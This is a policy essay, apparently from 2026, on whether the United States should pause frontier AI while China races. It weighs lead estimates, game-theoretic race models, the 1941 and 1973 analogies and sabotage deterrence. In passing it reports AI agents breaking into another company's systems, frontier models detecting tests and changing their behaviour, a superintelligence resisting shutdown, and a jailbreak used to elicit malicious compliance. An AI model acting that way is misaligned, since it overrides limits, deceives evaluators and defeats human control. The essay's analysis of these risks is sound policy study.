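Trade negotiators took over the subject of AI. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described this as practical because the trade teams already met often, and predicted that the talks would lean toward trade questions, including export controls. The drawback for safety is that either side could hold up a precaution they both want until it gets something else in return.

Chinese suspicion of American motives began before the slowdown calls. In July state media and commentators said that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). A few days earlier China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

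Trump received Xi at the White House on September 24, after Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met to discuss trade and AI. Two days later, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

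Bessent described the plan in a speech in New York on November 10. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and each could alert the other directly to serious incidents. He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow down. A week after the speech, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

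The channel addresses the fear of provocation, but not rival advantage. In July OpenAI's agents broke into another American company's systems. If they had broken into a Chinese power grid, Chinese leaders might have taken it for an attack by the US government and retaliated. A prompt message from Washington would make that less likely, but it would not reassure a government that is afraid of slowing down alone. Exchanging test methods is more relevant to that fear, because a conditional pause would need an agreed way to measure what each side's models can do. Neither government has said it wants to use the exchange for this purpose.

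Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump said they would do "some joint guardrails" on AI and that superintelligence "may be too super". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in November 2024 that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's short published record of the Shenzhen meeting adds little detail.

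Neither country has to fall behind in the AI race to keep humans involved in military decisions, which probably made it easier to accept. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and repeated that American labs needed to keep their lead. That same week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers.

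It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate meeting. The two presidents evidently discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government appears to have announced a working session. According to Kanchwala, the South China Morning Post reported in early December that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was uncertain, and that Bessent and He had apparently not held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong said that the two countries still needed to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

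## Does it follow that the United States cannot pause because China will not?

Scott Bessent's reason for not slowing AI in September 2026, that America cannot pause because China will not, skips several steps. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. China is close enough to overtake the United States during a pause.
2. China would not slow down.
3. Coming second would be worse for the United States than the danger in the warning.
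4. A lone American pause would not remove that danger, because China would create it anyway.

The argument needs only three of the four premises. Suppose China is close behind and will not slow down. An American who thinks coming second is worse than the danger should want to race even if a pause would make AI perfectly safe. One who thinks China would create the same danger anyway should expect no safety from pausing alone, and so should reject a pause that has even a small drawback. A critic therefore has to show that China is not close behind, that it would slow down too, or that both of the other premises are false.

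The answer also depends on how long the pause would last, because the argument about China could hold for a long halt but not for a short delay. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted weeks. Dario Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, and some researchers want to stop until they know how to build superintelligence safely.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Bessent has given one of the lowest estimates of the American lead. In April 2026 he said it was three to six months, according to a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald. A month later he told a White House briefing that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. He does not seem to have explained how he arrived at either description.

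Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. In a separate comparison covering 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. This comparison was not between countries, but leading Chinese models are often open-weight, so China's lag on the index may now be shorter.

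The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, estimated a longer lag of about eight months, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. It was comparing the leading American models with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model so far. DeepSeek's own report had rated the model more favorably. CAISI used some private tests, which a developer cannot prepare for, and that may be one reason its figure is higher than Epoch's.

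In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimated America's AI lead over China at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Nine months is also the upper figure in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Anthropic's much larger figure is a forecast. Its *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead in May 2026. It said a lead of 12 to 24 months might be possible by 2028 if Washington stopped chip smuggling, cut off the overseas data centers where Chinese companies use American chips, and suppressed distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and has lobbied for these measures, so it has an interest in a high estimate of their effect.

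Percentages can make the gap between American and Chinese AI models look trivial, even though a small difference in scores can take months to make up. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) treats the 2.7 percent difference in Stanford's AI Index as a sign that the gap has largely closed.

China's lag in months can also shrink without China getting any closer in ability, if American developers speed up. The best score on Epoch's index rose 28 points in 32 months, from about 126 in March 2023 to 154 in November 2025. It then rose another 20 points in a year, to the 174 that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. American developers needed about nine months to gain eight points at the earlier speed, and about five months at the later one.

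Most of these figures come from comparing released models. OpenAI said in September that it had a stronger unreleased model, so the real American lead may be longer.

### How long a pause would the lead allow?

Suppose that the lead is L months, that China keeps its present speed, and that the United States slows to a fraction f of that speed. China then draws level after this many months:

**L / (1 − f)**

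| Estimate of the lead | Full stop (f = 0) | Half speed (f = 0.5) | 80 percent speed (f = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bessent, 3 to 6 months | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 12 months | 15 to 30 months |
| Epoch AI's average, 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 35 months |
| CAISI, 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 40 months |
| Wang, 6 to 9 months | 6 to 9 months | 12 to 18 months | 30 to 45 months |
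| Anthropic's goal for 2028, 12 to 24 months | 12 to 24 months | 24 to 48 months | 60 to 120 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but it does not delay AI any more in total. With a seven-month lead, the United States could stop for seven months or run at half speed for 14. At half speed, it would do seven months' worth of work in those 14 months, so either option would use up the lead and leave it seven months behind where it would have been.

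Amodei wrote in September that pacing could gain a year or two without sacrificing the American lead, but only Anthropic's conditional forecast gives the United States a large enough lead for that. If the other estimates are right, the United States would fall behind unless China slowed down too, either by agreement or because it lacked chips.

The companies' actual measures cause far less delay. According to modeling by Lifland and his colleagues, Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research would, if a company kept it up, delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates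 would delay the same milestone by three and a half to five months. Even Bessent's figure for the US lead is much longer than the delay from Anthropic's current measures, but the legal requirement might use up most or all of that lead.

### Would China keep its speed?

The table assumes, probably too pessimistically, that Chinese progress would continue unchanged while America slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, data and talent from what they get from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, stolen secrets, help from American models and, above all, distillation. If American companies released stronger models less often, Chinese developers would have less to copy. They could still catch up with the last American model, but to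 overtake it they would have to make more discoveries of their own.

Chinese developers would also be working with far less computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Wang also gives a ratio of seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives ten to one.

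Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses a ratio of nine and argues that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. Speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power here because researchers cannot split every problem into parallel experiments. If a pause ended with the two sides level, the American lab would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month and rebuild a seven-month lead in about eight months.

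But if American labs worked almost twice as fast, their lead should be growing by nearly 11 months a year, and Epoch's figures show nothing close to that. Either Parrack's estimate is too high or Chinese developers are making up the difference by copying. If copying is the explanation, export controls and better security would protect the American lead more than speed would. Parrack makes a similar point about espionage, since a lead is worth little if a rival can quickly steal it.

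National totals of computing power can also mislead. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, China needs only enough computing power in one place for one lab to keep up, not as much as the United States has in total. The think tank judged that China had enough chips to match a training cluster of 100,000, and possibly one of 300,000 to 500,000, but expected a single frontier model to require millions by 2030.

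Slowing down might delay AI development less than it seems. Parrack notes that OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. This argument is plausible for accidents, but it cannot justify a delay of a year or more.

So China could plausibly overtake the United States during a complete stop of a year, but the case that it could do so during a delay of a few weeks or under a mild speed limit is weak. Parrack also argues for limiting research while continuing to deploy AI, which gives less support for halting research altogether.

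### Has China refused a deal?

When American officials say that China will not slow down, they could mean that it would carry on if the United States slowed down alone. That is very likely true, because China would be closing the gap without giving anything up.

They could also mean that China would refuse a verifiable deal in which each side slowed down only if the other did. There is much less evidence for this, because Washington has not offered such a deal. Chinese officials and state media rejected calls from American companies, which came with demands for tighter controls on chips. In his November essay, Amodei still asks the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Beijing's dislike of that combination is weak evidence of how it would respond to a better offer.

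A mutual slowdown would preserve the American lead, but China could fall further behind if the race continues. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If AI soon does most AI research, the side with more chips could widen its lead. Beijing might value a slowdown as protection against this, but the same reasoning could make the United States less willing to agree.

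Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be talks on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic also thinks safety talks would go best if the United States had a large lead. Both views are reasons to build a lead before negotiating, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that China would refuse in any case.

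Lifland would pause first, to gain time and show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Backing an offer with a two-month full stop would use up less than a third of the average US lead that Epoch estimates. Amodei considers any pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

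The Soviet germ weapons program shows that a signature alone would not be enough. Large data centers are hard to hide, but an outsider cannot easily tell what the chips inside are doing, so a deal would need inspectors or some technical way to check.

### Is coming second worse than the danger?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and compress a decade of progress into about a year. The first country to reach that point could, in his view, set vast numbers of artificial researchers to work on weapons. He drew a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with much newer technology destroyed Iraq's army with few losses of its own. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might be just as decisive, perhaps even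 against a country with nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner also thought that a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the leading country could give up part of it to take precautions. This is an argument for pausing at some point, since a lead doesn't make AI safer if the country never gives up any of it.

Anthropic worries more about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI might replace those people. The company also thinks an advantage in AI could turn into military power in weeks. If a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks.

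Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, stated the premise bluntly when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson quote him and disagree in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026).

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that the AI race has no finish line, because a new weapon gives its inventor an advantage only until others copy it, and AI is easier to copy than most weapons. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. DeepSeek matched the approach four months later, partly because o1 had shown that it could be done. So by racing ahead, the United States can also speed China up. They concede that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, have stayed with a few countries for decades, but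 that advantage depends more on factories and practical know-how than on ideas.

Arbel and Tokson think the United States could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to cripple China, through conquest or a threat of annihilation. If officials have this in mind, they think officials should say so.

Anthropic agrees that the contest has no finish line but disagrees with Arbel and Tokson about how long a lead would last. The company expects more computing power to produce better methods, which would help AI build its successors and widen the lead. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with chips and electricity eventually limiting progress. They wrote in May 2026, and Amodei says AI began to advance "drastically faster" that summer because it was helping to build the next generation. That is evidence against their view of the speed of progress, but not yet evidence that a lead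 would last, because the followers have sped up too.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that Aschenbrenner's own assumption, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is a reason not to race. If he is right, China would see an American attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and might attack before the system was ready. A race would also make the winner more likely to lose control of the system. If the winner kept control, whoever ran the system could become powerful enough to threaten democracy at home. If the advantage would not be decisive, a country could survive coming second.

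This is a good argument for a deal, but a weaker one for pausing alone. An American could accept every step of it and still think a decisive advantage is safer with Washington than with Beijing. Stefan Bauschard, a critic of the race story, concedes in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

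The question has no general answer, because it depends on how much safety a lone pause would buy. Let x be the chance of catastrophe if both countries race, and y the chance if only the United States pauses. Count a catastrophe as a loss of 100, coming second as a loss of S, and winning the race safely as no loss. Pausing alone is then the better choice when

**S < 100 × (x − y) / (1 − y)**

Suppose, for illustration, that x is 20 percent. If a lone pause would cut the risk to 5 percent, it is worthwhile as long as coming second is less than about 16 percent as bad as a catastrophe. If it would cut the risk only to 15 percent, the threshold falls to about 6 percent. If it would not cut the risk at all, it is not worthwhile, however small the loss from coming second. The formula is slightly biased toward racing because it assumes that the United States would win.

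### Would China create the danger anyway?

This premise fails for accidents with a company's own agents, such as OpenAI's in July. It is more plausible for a danger that any developer could create, such as a superintelligence that nobody controls.

Even then, a lone pause would gain some time. If American companies are seven months ahead and stop just before they reach a dangerous level, the world gets about seven more months before a Chinese company reaches it, and perhaps longer if Chinese companies have less to copy. It is true that China would eventually reach that level, so a pause would not remove the danger, but researchers could use those months to improve safety methods and defenses.

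How careful the rival would be also matters, and Anthropic presents evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. But this evidence is mainly about people misusing AI, and the most serious known loss of control, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved an American company's agents.

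A rival's caution may also depend on how close the race is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

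A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while losing would be worth s(1 − e). The follower prefers to cut corners and win when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore cannot safely choose more than

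**s = Δ / e**

If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can take every precaution. With Δ at 0.2 and e at 1, s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With the same lead, the chance falls to 60 percent if e is 0.5 and to zero if e is 0.2.

In this model, Hegseth's view that losing is worse than imperfect alignment implies an e of 1 or close to it. The more firmly both sides believe it, the fewer precautions the leader can take. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Two countries negotiating a slowdown need that knowledge to check on each other, but without an agreement they may only use it to judge how much safety they have to give up.

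The same formulas imply that the leader can sometimes do better by dropping out. A team with no competitor has no reason to cut corners, so it chooses full safety, and the former leader then scores 1 − e. When Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, dropping out scores 0.5 and racing scores 0.4. In general, dropping out is better when Δ is less than e(1 − e), which is never the case when e is 1.

This is too optimistic about AI in 2026. China has several leading developers, and they would keep racing each other if every American company stopped. The model also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it takes the time, while Lifland thinks a year or two would be too short. But China would create the same danger anyway only if its developers were just as reckless without an American rival, and that is not obvious.

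### Two possible games

Suppose both countries choose at the same time whether to slow down or race. Each gets 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. A country that slows down alone gets 1. The conclusion can reverse depending on how much a country gets by racing alone.

Suppose first that racing alone is worth 5. The first number in each box is the American result and the second is the Chinese.

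| | China slows | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows down, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better either way, and China is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2 each, though they would get 4 each if both slowed down. With these payoffs, American officials would be right not to slow down unilaterally, even if they were certain that China would slow down.

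Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 3, because a country that wins the race may still lose control of what it builds.

| | China slows | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The best American choice now depends on what China does. If p is the chance that China slows down, slowing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to the United States and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Slowing is better when p is above 50 percent. This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to slow down if it is confident enough that the other will.

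The 50 percent threshold depends on how bad it is to slow down alone. If the payoff for slowing down alone were 0, the United States would need to be more than 67 percent sure that China would slow down too, and if it were −5, more than 87.5 percent. So even in an assurance game, someone who believes that coming second would be a disaster could sensibly demand near certainty.

Both tables assume that slowing alone is worse than a race, which is what Hegseth and his critics disagree about. If a race were so dangerous that slowing alone was worth 2.5, the United States should slow down in the second table whatever China did.

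Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is closer to an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. That seems right for leaders who take the warnings seriously, because racing alone does not protect anyone from an AI that escapes control. It is less clearly right for leaders who expect to keep control. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests he would put the value of racing alone nearer 5. One such leader is enough to prevent mutual restraint, because if racing alone is worth 3 to the United States but 5 to China, China will race, and the best American reply is to race too.

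Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma can still reach a deal if they play repeatedly and can detect cheating. Suppose each gets 4 per round while both pause. A country that cheats gets 5 once, and then both race and get 2 in every later round, so the cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 in each round after that. If it gives each round w times the weight of the one before, cheating leaves it no better off when 2w / (1 − w) is at least 1, which means w is at least one third. Most governments care about the future more than that. But a single round of undetected cheating might be enough to win for good, and then there would be no later rounds in which the cheater would lose anything. The speed at which inspectors could catch cheating therefore matters as much as the size of the lead.

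We cannot tell from the present race which game the two countries are in, because in either game both will race if each expects the other to. Even in an assurance game, Bessent's prediction that China will not pause could be true just because Chinese leaders expect that the United States will not pause. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race helps create one in this way, since each side takes the other's investment as proof that it has to hurry.

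## How far do 1941 and 1973 resemble the AI case?

Stalin in 1941, Meir in 1973 and American officials in 2026 each rejected a possible response to a warning because of what they thought someone else would do. Stalin refused to order an alert, Meir refused to strike first, and the American officials refused to pause AI development while China continued.

| | Stalin, June 1941 | Meir, October 6, 1973 | AI, 2026 |
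| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the danger come from? | The German army | The Egyptian and Syrian armies | Systems that the warned parties are building, and similar ones that rivals are building |
| Who would react to the step? | Germany, by attacking | The United States, by withholding support | Rival companies and China, by carrying on |
| Did the leader believe the warning? | Mostly not, until the invasion began | Yes, as nearly certain | Company heads mostly say they do, and officials disagree |
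| Was the feared reaction already under way? | Yes, Hitler had ordered preparations for the invasion | No, Washington had not yet decided how much to help | Yes, rivals are already developing frontier models |
| What did waiting cost? | Aircraft and border troops that an alert might have saved | Unknown, perhaps lives and ground on the Golan | Unknown, anything from nothing to a catastrophe |
| Could the leader reverse the step? | Yes, within days | No | Yes, but without recovering the lost time |

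The cases differ most in the source of the danger. Stalin could not call off the German invasion, nor could Meir call off the Arab attack, so they could only limit the damage. An AI company can avoid an accident with its own agents by not building or running them. For such accidents, the share of the loss that acting averts (r) can be close to 1, higher than any alert or air strike could have achieved. This share is lower when the warning concerns a system that a rival could also build.

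Warnings of an invasion can also be more exact than warnings about AI. Hitler had put his order in writing, and Marwan could say which day the Egyptians would attack and how far they meant to advance. Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, note that a technology can cause a strategic surprise "without human intention or direct involvement at all". A system that nobody has built yet has no war plan for a spy to steal, so a leader who waits for an AI warning as specific as Marwan's may never get one.

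AI developers can study the danger directly by experimenting on their own models. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behavior in response. A reassuring test result could then mislead a developer, much as planted reports of a German ultimatum misled Stalin.

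In September 2026, Bessent's view of the warnings was closer to Meir's, since he objected to a pause without disputing the danger. Trump's was closer to Stalin's, since he said the harms would not happen. Riekhof and Lin list several reasons why officials who have been warned are still unprepared, such as because the warning came too early, the event seemed unlikely, other threats were more urgent, or the experts' message did not suit their agenda. Their list does not include the reason Bessent gave, which was fear of the consequences of acting.

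### A reaction that is already under way

Hitler had already decided to invade, so a Soviet alert could not have caused the war, and Stalin was wrong to fear that it would. Chinese companies have likewise already decided to build frontier models, but this makes the American fear of a rival's gain more justified, because a rival who is certain to continue will gain on anyone who stops. Stalin's mistake is therefore no reason to think that American officials are making one. Better intelligence about Chinese plans would only make it more certain that China would gain on the United States during a pause.

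Meir feared a reaction that had not begun and that she could still influence. The same may be partly true of China. Its leaders might respond to an American slowdown with one of their own, but nobody has tested this with a firm offer.

Meir had good reason to be careful about a strike, because she could not have taken it back. A company that pauses a training run can restart it at any time, but going ahead may be irreversible. Rendall and colleagues think people could no longer stop a system that was determined to resist them once it had become superintelligent. The Soviet Union and Israel both recovered from terrible first days of war, but a country that lost control of such a system might not recover.

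This means waiting could do far more harm than it did in 1941 or 1973. But waiting hurt Stalin because the attack did come, on June 22. If dangerous AI is many years away, or turns out to be easy to control, another year without a pause may do very little harm.

### What does carrying on buy?

Meir gained Kissinger's help at the United Nations and a moral claim on American weapons by holding back. The United States knew she had given something up for its sake and could reward her. A country that ignores an AI warning has no such supporter. A company that carries on despite the warning gets money from customers and investors, but a country mainly gains a better position against its rival, and the value of that position depends on how long it lasts.

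*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage would drive an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental work. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that building AGI first would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. RAND adds that a country or company that loses the sprint could pull ahead later if it were even modestly better at withstanding AI accidents, and that this advantage matters more the worse the accidents are. If that is right, an official who takes the warnings seriously should value finishing first less.

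A country that ignores warnings about AI could also lose its allies' support. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that if a country let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, even its allies would be gravely concerned, because a loss of control would threaten them too. This is still only a prediction, but it would reverse the situation of 1973, when Israel risked losing an ally's support by acting on a warning.

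### Could a bid for superintelligence provoke an attack?

An AI pause is very unlikely to make anyone attack, but racing might. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known case that racing could provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals would sabotage any country's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

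The argument starts from the premise that a country that alone had superintelligence could quickly invent weapons nobody else could counter, and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the system peacefully. They would also have to act early, because the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. During a recursion, a lead of a few months could turn into an enormous gap in ability.

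The rivals would also have the means to act. Frontier AI depends on data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground, on companies with weak security, and on a fragile supply of chips. A rival could corrupt a training run by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, destroy a data center with missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat alone would deter countries from seeking dominance.

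Such an attack would be preventive and not preemptive, so Reiter's count of preemptive wars says little about how likely it is.

Some American analysts are already discussing attacks on Chinese AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported the views of Jacob Stokes of CNAS. The article's summary is milder than its headline, describing a call for the United States to start preparing drills.

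In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson writes that the American lead in AI may provoke China to move first. He thinks that after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, Xi could reasonably fear a disastrous cyberattack, and that China's most obvious response would be to take control of Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. China could do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging the United States to resist. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly warns that Washington's winner-take-all view of AI increases the risk of conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan. Less than six months after Ferguson's paper came out in June 2026, Xi was discussing AI with Trump in Shenzhen, so the danger was probably less immediate than Ferguson thought.

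### Would rivals really do it?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat is credible. In 2018 the United States declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They would also have trouble deciding when to act, because AI improves in small steps and no single step seems to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a recognizable line, and that deterrence can work even when the line is somewhat vague.

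Governments may find it harder to detect that a rival has crossed the line than to decide where the line is. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can count chips and data centers but can easily miss a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a push toward superintelligence and sabotage it. If each side knows that the other might attack by mistake, each has a reason to attack first.

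Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. They would reduce the dangers with inspections, regular talks and an agreed sequence of milder responses. This is a fair defense, but in making it they concede that a false alarm could start a conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a further objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). A country loses its program whether it stops or is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives a determined racer little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still make the racer spend money on protection and choose less alarming methods. This is a more modest claim than that sabotage would prevent the race.

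There are few precedents for peacetime sabotage of a nuclear-armed rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* notes that most past sabotage took place in wartime, and that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja point to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a war against a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity". They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, so disbelief in the AI warning may reduce the risk of war. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

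Recursive self-improvement in AI would create the same urgency as in 1914 and 1967, but the advantage of striking first is more doubtful because the victim could rebuild its data centers and might retaliate. The risk of provoking an attack is therefore probably low while AI progress is gradual, and would be much higher if one country began fully automated AI research that its rivals could detect but not match.

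### Opposite advice

The fear of provocation was a reason to ignore a warning in 1941, but in the AI case it is a reason to heed one, because heeding it means slowing down, which is less provocative than racing. The fear of rival advantage is a reason to keep racing, so an official who has both fears has to weigh one against the other.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* models how the fear of coming second can prevail even among countries that accept the warning. In the model, a country races if it expects to do better by leading than by following, even if it expects a loss from leading. Suppose it expects a loss of 10 from building AGI first and 30 from coming second. Racing is then better by 20. If racing also has a probability q of provoking an attack that adds a loss of 100, it remains the better choice only if 100q is less than 20, so q must be below 0.2.

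The paper predicts that voluntary pauses will fail because they leave these payoffs unchanged. The main attraction of threatening sabotage is that a credible threat would change them. But the threat could also make the race worse. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States protects its data centers, conceals its progress and promises massive retaliation. China would then know less about American AI and have more reason to fear it.

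Reassurance might be safer than threats. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that preventive war is most plausible when a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could make such a promise believable, but that this would be difficult if its adversaries were already sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. Israel's reassuring message of October 5, 1973, failed because Sadat had already decided to attack. As far as anyone outside Beijing can tell, China has not decided to attack over American AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

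### How much can a few famous cases prove?

Ferguson compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He also compares the leading AI companies to the five mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a lucrative, unregulated new market. He wants an arms control agreement with China and a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

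Ferguson admits that the nuclear analogy is imperfect, and it may even count against his fear of a Chinese first move. During the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, spied on the American program and built its own bomb, but it did not attack the United States. He attributes this partly to American self-restraint, which he thinks is much weaker today.

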